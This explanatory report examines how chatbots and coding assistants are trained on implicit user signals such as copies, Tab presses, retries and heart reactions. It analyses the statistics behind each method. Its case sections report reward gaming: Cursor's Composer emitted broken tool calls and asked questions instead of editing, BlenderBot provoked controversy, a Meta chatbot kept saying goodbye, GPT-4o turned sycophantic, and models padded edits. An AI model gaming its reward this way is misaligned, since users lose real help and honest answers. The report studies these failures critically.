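copy rate of A ÷ copy rate of B = (e × satisfied with A) ÷ (e × satisfied with B)

Suppose only satisfied users copy a response, and they are equally likely to copy either of two responses to the same prompt. If users copy A in 20% of displays and B in 10%, then A satisfies twice as many people as B, whether the true rates are 80% and 40% or 40% and 20%. This comparison doesn't extend to different prompts, because satisfied users may copy some kinds of response more often than others. A factual answer with a 20% copy rate may satisfy fewer people than a comforting reply with a 2% rate.

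For many kinds of training, this is enough. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores, multiplying all of a prompt's scores by the same number changes nothing. The table shows four answers to a factual question, where half of satisfied users copy, and four equally good replies in a conversation, where only a twentieth do:

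| Users who are satisfied | Copy rate, factual question | Copy rate, conversation | Advantage in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 4% | +1.34 |
| 60% | 30% | 3% | +0.45 |
| 40% | 20% | 2% | −0.45 |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | −1.34 |

A reward model that simply predicted copies would therefore give the right advantages, without any estimate of what silence means.

This depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Han and Hu describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the average. The best factual answer would then have an advantage of 0.15 and the best conversational reply 0.015. Both numbers have the right sign, but the assistant would learn mostly from requests whose answers people tend to copy.

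Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback too, because it magnifies errors in the reward model. An error of one percentage point is small compared with the gaps between the factual answers, but as large as the gaps between neighbouring conversational replies. It takes about 180 displays of each answer to tell the best two factual answers apart with reasonable confidence, and about 2,700 displays of each reply to do the same for the best two conversational replies.

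Some unwanted copying does no harm. Wang and colleagues assume that only satisfied users copy, but people also copy bad answers to complain about them or to ask another chatbot for a correction. If 50% of satisfied users copy and 10% of dissatisfied ones do, the copy rate is:

copy rate = 10% + 40% × share satisfied

Users still copy a better answer more often. If both percentages depend only on the prompt, subtracting the group average removes the 10%, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 40%.

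The ranking can fail when the answer itself affects how readily people copy. Suppose a short answer satisfies 80% of users, but only 20% of those copy it because the rest can remember it. A long answer to the same question satisfies 50%, of whom 60% copy it to keep the details. The copy rates are 16% and 30%, so the worse answer looks almost twice as good. The order reverses whenever the worse answer's advantage in copying among satisfied users (here 3 times) is larger than the better answer's advantage in satisfaction (here 1.6 times).

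Length is only one such influence. People may copy a table or a block of code more readily than an explanation they can understand and remember. They may also stop reading a long answer before they reach the useful part, so how likely they are to examine it can depend on the answer too. GRPO can't remove these effects, because they differ between answers to the same prompt. It can make them worse, since an assistant that gets higher scores for long, easily copied answers will learn to write more of them.

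Even if copying depended only on the prompt, the log might not contain the comparisons the developer needs. People rarely send the same prompt twice, so the reward model has to learn from similar ones. If the old assistant gave long answers to factual questions and short replies in conversation, a model that couldn't fully distinguish the two kinds of request might attribute the extra copying of factual answers to their length. It would then score long answers higher everywhere. Similarly, in the news example, a ranker that couldn't identify fresh articles attributed their popularity to their position.

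Giving users one of several answers at random would break the link between the kind of request and the length of the answer. It would also keep one version of the assistant from having its answers copied more often because it served different people. But it would not show why people copied the long answers more often. A developer could lower the scores of long answers to compensate, but some users want the extra detail, and the developer can't tell from copy rates how much of the difference comes from satisfaction and how much from the need to keep a record.

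## What happened when coding tools were trained on suggestions users did not accept?

Code completion avoids several problems that make silence hard to interpret in chat. A suggestion appears at the cursor, where the programmer is often looking, and one key, usually Tab, accepts it. Accepting saves typing, so a programmer who wants the code has a reason to press the key, whereas a satisfied chat user often has no reason to copy anything. Feedback also arrives within seconds and in enormous amounts. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that in 2025 the code editor Cursor ran its completion model, Cursor Tab, more than 400 million times a day.

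### When does silence count as a rejection?

Unlike pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, ignoring one has no obvious moment at which it happens. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open-source demonstration of Cursor's approach, the software logs a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes any other edit.

Ten seconds may be too short a wait before counting a suggestion as rejected. Hutchison and colleagues gave a completion tool called Clover to 55 students and found that the average time between a suggestion's appearance and the student's next action was 12.2 seconds. Individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. The 10-second rule would therefore have logged many rejections while students were still reading or thinking. It would also count a suggestion as rejected if a student accepted it slowly by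 typing it out by hand, because typing is an edit. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* uses a 30-second limit instead, so pressing Tab after 20 seconds would count as accepting the suggestion there but would be too late under the 10-second rule.

RLinf didn't have enough real users, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 in their place. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9. This is evidence that the training software works, but it doesn't show whether a missing Tab press is a good label.

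Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used data from 21 programmers who had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about their code. A model that predicted acceptance from ordinary logs was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the labels raised this to 83.6%. The programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted, and this may have influenced their labels.

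Some developers accept more suggestions than others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. The two most important predictors of acceptance were the version of the editor and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. The editor's version may partly reflect the quality of the suggestions, because newer editors tended to come with newer models, but the developer's history is not a property of the suggestion.

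The interface also affects how often users dismiss suggestions. In GitHub Copilot, an ignored suggestion could disappear and then return in a different visual form. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which the editor stopped bringing these suggestions back. Explicit dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances, although both groups used the same model. Training on the earlier dismissals would have penalised the model partly because the editor repeated suggestions.

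### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor wanted its model to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this with a simplified reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer does not accept it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

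0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. To set the threshold at 40% instead, Cursor could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Its actual reward is more complicated, and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

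This is more defensible than labelling every ignored suggestion as bad code. Unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer, so if people rarely accept suggestions in a certain situation, there is a case for showing fewer of them, whatever the reason. But the model can still learn to withhold good code. Suppose 60% of programmers look at a suggestion, and 40% of those want it and press Tab. The acceptance rate is 24%, just below the threshold, so the model should learn to show nothing. If 70% looked, the rate would be 28%, and the model should learn to show the same code.

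### Learning from each response

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts a model's weights to increase its average reward. The rule is:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log P(output))

Moving the weights along the gradient of log P(output) makes that output more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. If the model shows the same suggestion in four identical situations and programmers accept it once, the rewards add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, and the changes cancel out. If they accept it twice, the total is 1, and the suggestion becomes more likely.

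The average in this formula is over outputs of the model that Cursor is updating. After each update, the existing log contains only the previous version's suggestions, which may differ from the new version's. Reweighting the old data can correct for this, but this correction becomes unreliable as the versions diverge. Cursor instead releases the new version to users and collects on-policy data, meaning feedback on that version's own outputs. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

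A penalty can also fall on the wrong part of a suggestion. Alibaba Cloud, describing its Qoder NEXT editing model, notes that accepted and rejected edits often begin with the same long stretch of code. It gives the example of a programmer who changes the suggestion `obj.getName()` to `obj.getDisplayName()`. A penalty on the whole suggestion would make `obj.get` less likely too, even though the programmer kept it.

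### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

The new Cursor Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and the number they did not accept would fall from 700 to about 487.

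GitHub has reported similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. Its training relied on curated examples and a language model that graded suggestions, rather than on raw acceptances. The last column multiplies the first two changes together, assuming that programmers did the same amount of coding with each version:

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
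|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release seems to have given programmers more suggestions they wanted to accept. The other releases mainly removed suggestions that people would not have accepted. That helps if those suggestions were distracting. Some developers told GitHub that they wanted fewer interruptions, but others wanted a more assertive tool.

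Neither number measures whether the accepted code was correct, whether it stayed in the file or whether the programmer finished sooner. They also leave out suggestions that programmers found helpful to read but did not accept.

### When is a suggestion worth showing?

Mozannar and colleagues work out the display threshold from the programmer's time. If the tool shows a suggestion, the programmer spends time checking it, then either accepts and edits it or writes the code unaided:

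time if shown = checking + p × editing + (1 − p) × writing

Without the suggestion, the programmer just spends the writing time. Showing it saves time on average when:

p > checking ÷ (writing − editing)

If a suggestion takes 4 seconds to check and 4 to edit, and the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, the threshold is 4 ÷ (20 − 4), or 25%, the same as in Cursor's example. For a single word that takes 1 second to check, 2 to write and none to edit, it is 50%. Any time the programmer spends waiting for the suggestion raises the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore only an approximation. Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate the exact threshold in practice, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time.

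Mozannar and colleagues built a filter to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, using 168,807 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. In the logs, continuing to type counted as a rejection. On past data, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. A stricter setting could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Because programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, the stricter setting would have hidden about one in five of the ones they accepted. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that it would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but subtracting all the lost acceptances gives about 38%.

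Copilot already used a filter of this general kind. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion.

Live tests show the same trade-off, with a higher acceptance rate but less help. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in JetBrains code editors that were trained to treat ignored suggestions and presses of the Escape key alike, as negatives. The acceptance rate rose by 33–48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%. The fall was not statistically significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, so the experiment could easily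 have missed a real loss.

The filter in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* uses typing speed, pauses and similar behaviour to decide whether to request a suggestion. After the filter was introduced, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and about 35% of requests were blocked. Even if programmers would have accepted none of the blocked suggestions, removing them would have raised the rate to only about 28%. Something else probably changed too, such as the tasks or the mix of users. The study had only nine regular users and compared periods before and after the change, so it can't separate these causes.

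Filters also limit what a company can learn later, because the log contains no responses to the suggestions they hid. JetBrains switches its filters off to collect training data for new ones, but this makes the product noticeably worse, so it collects less data than it would like. Cursor Tab has the same problem if its model wrongly learns to make no suggestion in some situation. Policy gradient training relies on the model behaving somewhat randomly, so the model may still make the suggestion occasionally, but the rarer this becomes, the longer it takes to correct the mistake. A more reliable check is to show users a small random share of the suggestions that a filter would hide.

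### Accepting without checking

All these methods treat acceptance as success, but a programmer can accept bad code. To see how carefully students were reading, Hutchison and colleagues had Clover sometimes show a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as `count--` when the student needed `count++`. Students who accepted it failed the attention check. The researchers had not told them about these checks in advance.

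Students who pressed Tab more often failed far more of the checks (the correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Part of this is automatic, because someone who accepts everything will also accept the wrong suggestions. But accepting more often was not linked to better work either. Its correlation with the number of tests a student's program passed was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Slow accepts, which a log of Tab presses alone would miss, were associated with fewer failed checks.

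The average student pressed Tab to accept a suggestion about 35 times, and immediately edited or deleted the code in about half of those cases. A company that trained on these presses would get most of its positive examples from the students who accepted suggestions most freely. The study involved one programming problem in one university course, and professionals may check suggestions more carefully.

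A test of Microsoft's newest Copilot model shows why it helps to measure what happens after programmers accept a suggestion. The model replaced two others, and in a randomised test the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of accepted characters still in the file 30 seconds later fell by 13.3%. After further changes to the editor, a second test found no significant loss. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an earlier Copilot model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Counting characters favours longer suggestions, which raise the total even if programmers keep the same proportion of them.

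Rewarding acceptance alone has the opposite bias, towards short suggestions. The first line of a ten-line function is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering less at a time. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict acceptance and using it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the highest-scoring version was at most a fifth as long as the full solution for more than 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size, which may reduce this bias.

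Microsoft uses acceptances less directly. It found that rules based on recorded outcomes did not select good enough training examples, because programmers accept some poor edits and ignore some good ones. A language model therefore grades the suggestions during training. Microsoft repeatedly adjusted this grader's instructions by comparing its grades with programmers' responses to past suggestions. As a result, an ignored suggestion no longer automatically leads to a penalty.

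### Avoiding judgement

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of collecting users' responses, updating the model, testing it and releasing it, which can repeat as often as every five hours. In a 2026 comparison using Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and that of users sending a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%.

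A code completion disappears unless the programmer accepts it, whereas an agent's edit stays unless someone removes it. So if the programmer never reads the code, a completion looks like a failure and an agent's edit looks like a success.

Training on live use also produced two failures. Composer sends commands called tool calls, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose that on a hard task it makes a valid call 90% of the time and a broken one 10%, and the valid calls usually lead to a bad score. Training makes the valid calls less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely, even though they never earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

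In the second failure, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Its rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

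In both cases, the model's own behaviour determined whether an attempt received a score. When some actions can be penalised and others are not scored, training can favour the unscored ones, whether or not they help the user. The success rate can even improve. Suppose an agent edits code for 100 requests and 60 of the edits last. If it instead asks a question in the 40 hardest cases and 45 of its remaining 60 edits last, its success rate rises from 60% to 75%, but 15 fewer users have a lasting edit. Dividing by all requests, rather than only those with an edit, would show the loss.

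Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done. But users' displeasure can correct the model only if it affects the reward, and in these two cases the reward missed some of it. Cursor Tab deliberately gives the model a similar way to avoid a penalty, by assigning a reward of zero when it shows no suggestion. This works as intended if the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions are right, but if a short time limit turns too many acceptances into rejections, the model will learn to withhold suggestions too often.

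One remedy is to grade inaction as well. When Microsoft's model suggests nothing where the training example contains an edit, a separate grader decides whether making no suggestion was reasonable. Rewarding a model for doing more can cause a different problem. When Microsoft added a bonus for responses with several edits, its models learned to pad their responses with changes such as trivial comments, and the company dropped the bonus.

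## What happened when chatbots were trained on whether users stayed, retried or reacted?

Chat has no equivalent of the Tab key, so developers who train chatbots on users' behaviour have to decide what a missing response means. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried two opposite interpretations on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

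Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models, each using a different rule to label replies as good or bad. Under the first rule, a reply was bad if the user didn't write again. Under the second, it was bad only if the user pressed a button to regenerate it, so silence counted as approval. If a user read a reply and closed the app, that reply was bad under the first rule and good under the second. Under the third, a reply was good only if the user continued without retrying.

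Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself stayed the same. This limits the damage a faulty reward can do, because the chatbot might have written any of the four replies anyway.

Separate groups of new users then talked to each version for 30 days. The table compares them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

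| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the "no retry" rule clearly beat the continuation rule, but its difference from the combined rule could be due to chance.

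The continuation rule produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a developer who judged the versions by conversation length would have chosen it over versions that brought back more people.

Counting silence as approval can work here even if many silent users were unimpressed, because the reward model only has to rank four drafts of the same reply. Suppose 20% of users would dislike one draft and 40% would dislike another, and a tenth of those who dislike a draft press retry. The retry rates are then 2% and 4%, so a model that treats everyone else as satisfied will score the drafts at 98% and 96% instead of 80% and 60%, but it will still pick the better one. As with copy rates, the ranking can fail if the draft affects how readily people react.

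The continuation rule counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, however good the conversation was. Talkative users also supply most of the successes, so the reward model may learn mostly what they like. For example, one person who receives 50 replies produces 49 successes and one failure, while ten people who each leave after one reply produce ten failures and no successes.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies on a scale of one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, ± 2.5 points), while one trained to predict three or more raised it by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking top ratings. That fits the success of the retry rule, which also uses complaints as a training signal.

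### What a chatbot does to get an answer

Retention figures don't show how the replies themselves changed. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined this with logs from Meta's BlenderBot, which contained 3.1 million messages from the bot. They trained classifiers on different signs that a reply had gone well. The bot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier chose one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and a language model checked both for unwanted behaviour:

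| A reply counted as good if the user | Preferred new reply | Preferred original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original bot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Wrote back | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrote back at least 20 words | 43% | 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Wrote back joyfully, in at least 5 words | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

All three rules count a user's departure as a failure. The last one also counts a reply of "Thanks, that helps" as a failure because it is too short.

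Rewarding any user response didn't make the bot's replies better, and may have made them more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot was provoking users into responding. Each percentage is based on only 200 replies, so the increase is from 34 controversial replies to 49. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 16. The evidence is stronger for the fall to 8.5% under the joy rule. The differences in unfriendliness are too small to rely on.

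The share of replies that sought information also rose, from 32.5% to 47.5% when the classifier rewarded any answer from the user, and to 60% when it rewarded longer user messages without negative sentiment. Some of the questions were irrelevant to the conversation. People tend to answer a question whether or not they like the conversation, so some of the extra responses could come from the form of the reply rather than its quality.

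The length of a conversation appears to depend only weakly on any one reply. Pang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether many more messages would follow, and these were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier, in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people vote on a chatbot's replies. The replies people voted for did not appear in longer conversations than other replies did.

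Jaques and colleagues also trained chatbots on signals such as laughter and positive sentiment in users' messages, but people didn't rate these chatbots higher than the original. The chatbots learned from only about 45,000 exchanges, whereas Chai had millions. At Chai, each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

### Meta's hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions went further than Chai's because it changed the chatbot's own weights. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are unambiguous and partly because users who gave them were more likely to return. But they scored every message without a heart as zero, and those zeros are highly ambiguous.

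Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of messages without one. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Each example included up to ten earlier exchanges, the user's latest message and the chatbot's answer. They used this set to train a reward model called P[Love] to predict the chance of a heart.

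They then trained three versions of a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' comparisons of answers, and the safety reward from annotators' judgements of harmful answers. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

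Finally, they released the versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to test safety | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

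The 28% increase in hearts is convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase might be due to chance. Its interval runs from just under 1% to 19%, and even that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Adding one to every score would leave those differences unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to 10%. By the formula for pairwise models, the helpfulness model would favour the first version's answer about 56% of the time for the gap of 0.25, and about 52% of the time for the smaller gap of 0.07.

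### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often gave a heart as they were leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye in response to a series of meaningless messages.

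Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often. Users seldom stop to say thanks when they are asked a question, so most questions get a 0 even when they are useful. Cursor's Composer instead drifted towards asking more questions, because its reward could not penalise edits it hadn't made.

The way each system treated silence also explains why this chatbot behaved differently from BlenderBot. BlenderBot asked more questions when a user's departure counted as a failure. This chatbot steered conversations toward an end, because a missing heart counted as a failure and users gave hearts at the end. Neither tendency shows whether users wanted longer or shorter conversations.

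Valid refusals scored low for a similar reason. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. The label is 0 whether the refusal was mistaken, correct but annoying, or correct but simply not something anyone would love. If an answer that complies has even a small chance of a heart, the reward model will score it higher than the refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

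Much of the gain in heart reactions came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. A user looking up a medicine's dose could get a warmer answer that was no more accurate.

They also tested whether a model can learn to compare answers that were labelled individually. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if a person had preferred it and 0 if not. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at comparing answers than one trained on the full pairs. This suggests that a model may not need pairs to learn to compare answers. But every 0 in this test marked an answer that someone had read and judged worse than another, while a 0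 in the heart data could have many other causes.

### A correlation of 0.95

Before the main experiment, Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. They calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95.

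This is good evidence that the reward model can predict which version will get more hearts, even though the lack of a heart is ambiguous. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful to a company deciding what to release. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes much of the uncertainty that comes from individual answers.

However, the reward model was predicting the same reaction it had learned from. If people give hearts to flattery, a model that detects flattery will predict hearts well. The correlation therefore can't show that versions with more hearts gave better answers, or that a low-scoring answer was bad.

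Even if the score correlates with hearts across ordinary versions, it may become unreliable once a chatbot trains on it. In this case it still ranked the versions correctly, as the average score rose by 18% and 33% and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. But the version with the highest score also repeatedly said goodbye, so the score could predict hearts correctly even as the conversation got worse.

Han and colleagues found that people who gave hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after they first used the chatbot, even allowing for how much they used it on the first day. But people who already like a product may both give hearts and come back, so persuading users to leave more hearts wouldn't necessarily make more of them return. The published results for the three versions don't include retention.

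### What laboratories did next

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

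Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that favourable reactions in user tests persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway. Those tests were unlikely to expose the problem if users also reacted well to the flattery. Meta's test had the same weakness because it measured success by hearts, although its separate helpfulness score did show a decline.

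A later project at Meta was more cautious about user signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, so a user who took fifteen minutes to reply would count as having left.

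In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided that such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions.
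- They often gave it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, had very different rates of positive reactions, so the model could score the activity instead of the answer.
- The model paid too much attention to how happy the user had already been before the latest answer.

Comparing several answers to the same message during training partly cancels out the last two problems, just as it partly cancels out differences between prompts when the signal is copy rates. It does not cancel out the first two, because the answers compared may include both a clarifying question and a full answer, or both a farewell and an attempt to continue the conversation.

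Nie and colleagues gave the predictions a smaller role, using them as extra scores when choosing which of the chatbot's own answers to train on. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased use in week-long randomised tests.

Version 12, the exception, shows that training too hard on a reward is still risky when the reward is based on annotators' preferences. A reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Use fell by 2.9% among people who used the chatbot. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

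### Do people want what keeps them there?

Most of these projects treated continued use as a sign of success, either in training or in testing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this can be a mistake even for a company that cares only about its users' happiness. It gives the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host might wrongly conclude that the guest would like more.

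Their mathematical model divides a person into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as what the person really wants. The person looks at one item after another, such as videos in a feed. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective part still wants more. There is also a chance p that impulse carries the person on to the next item regardless. Let v be the average value of a wanted item and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. For someone who chooses to visit:

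average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wants. The second covers the items they look at after they would rather have stopped, each of which costs them W and gives them nothing. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Net benefit of a visit |
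|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| More worth watching | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 5 | 3 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows both have sessions of seven items, so a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. In the last row a visit does more harm than good, so the reflective part of the person decides not to come. As the company makes its content harder to stop watching, it sees use rise steadily until the person abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if content differs only in how hard it is to stop watching, the content with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

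Impulse may matter less in chat than in a feed, because the user has to write something to get the next reply. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, having to make an active choice interrupts the impulse created by the previous item. But they also find that, even without impulse, people may stay longer because each item gives them less of what they came for, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spread a simple recipe over five exchanges would look more engaging than one that gave it in a single reply.

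One defence of engagement is that people who regret their visits will eventually stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this, because the reflective part of a user decides whether to visit. They suggest looking at how many people use a service as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become harder to stop watching rather than better.

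This check worked in Chai's experiment, where one reward did best on retention and a different one did best on conversation length. How a company counts use also matters. One measure in CharacterFlywheel is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all during the week. Suppose 100 people send ten messages each, and after an update 40 of them leave and the other 60 send 12 each. That measure would rise by 20%, even though total messages fell by 28%. Nie and colleagues also report how regularly everyone in the test group used the chatbot, which would reveal the loss of users.

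Retention is still a limited check. A person returns in both the first and third rows of the table, although the visit in the third is worth only a fifth as much to them. Retention is more sensitive when measured across many users, because those with better things to do leave sooner. But the model assumes that people judge correctly whether a visit is worthwhile, and it leaves out habit. Someone who enjoys being flattered, or who believes a wrong answer, may keep coming back. Good abandonment can also happen over a longer period, as when someone who has finished a tax return may have no reason to come back for a year.

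Retention is also too slow and too general to label individual answers. A user who returns after 30 days may have received hundreds of replies, and it is impossible to tell from the log which of them led the user to return. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from an answer than hearts are. Chai avoided this difficulty by training reward models on quick signals and using retention only to choose between them.

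## What else can show what a silent user thought?

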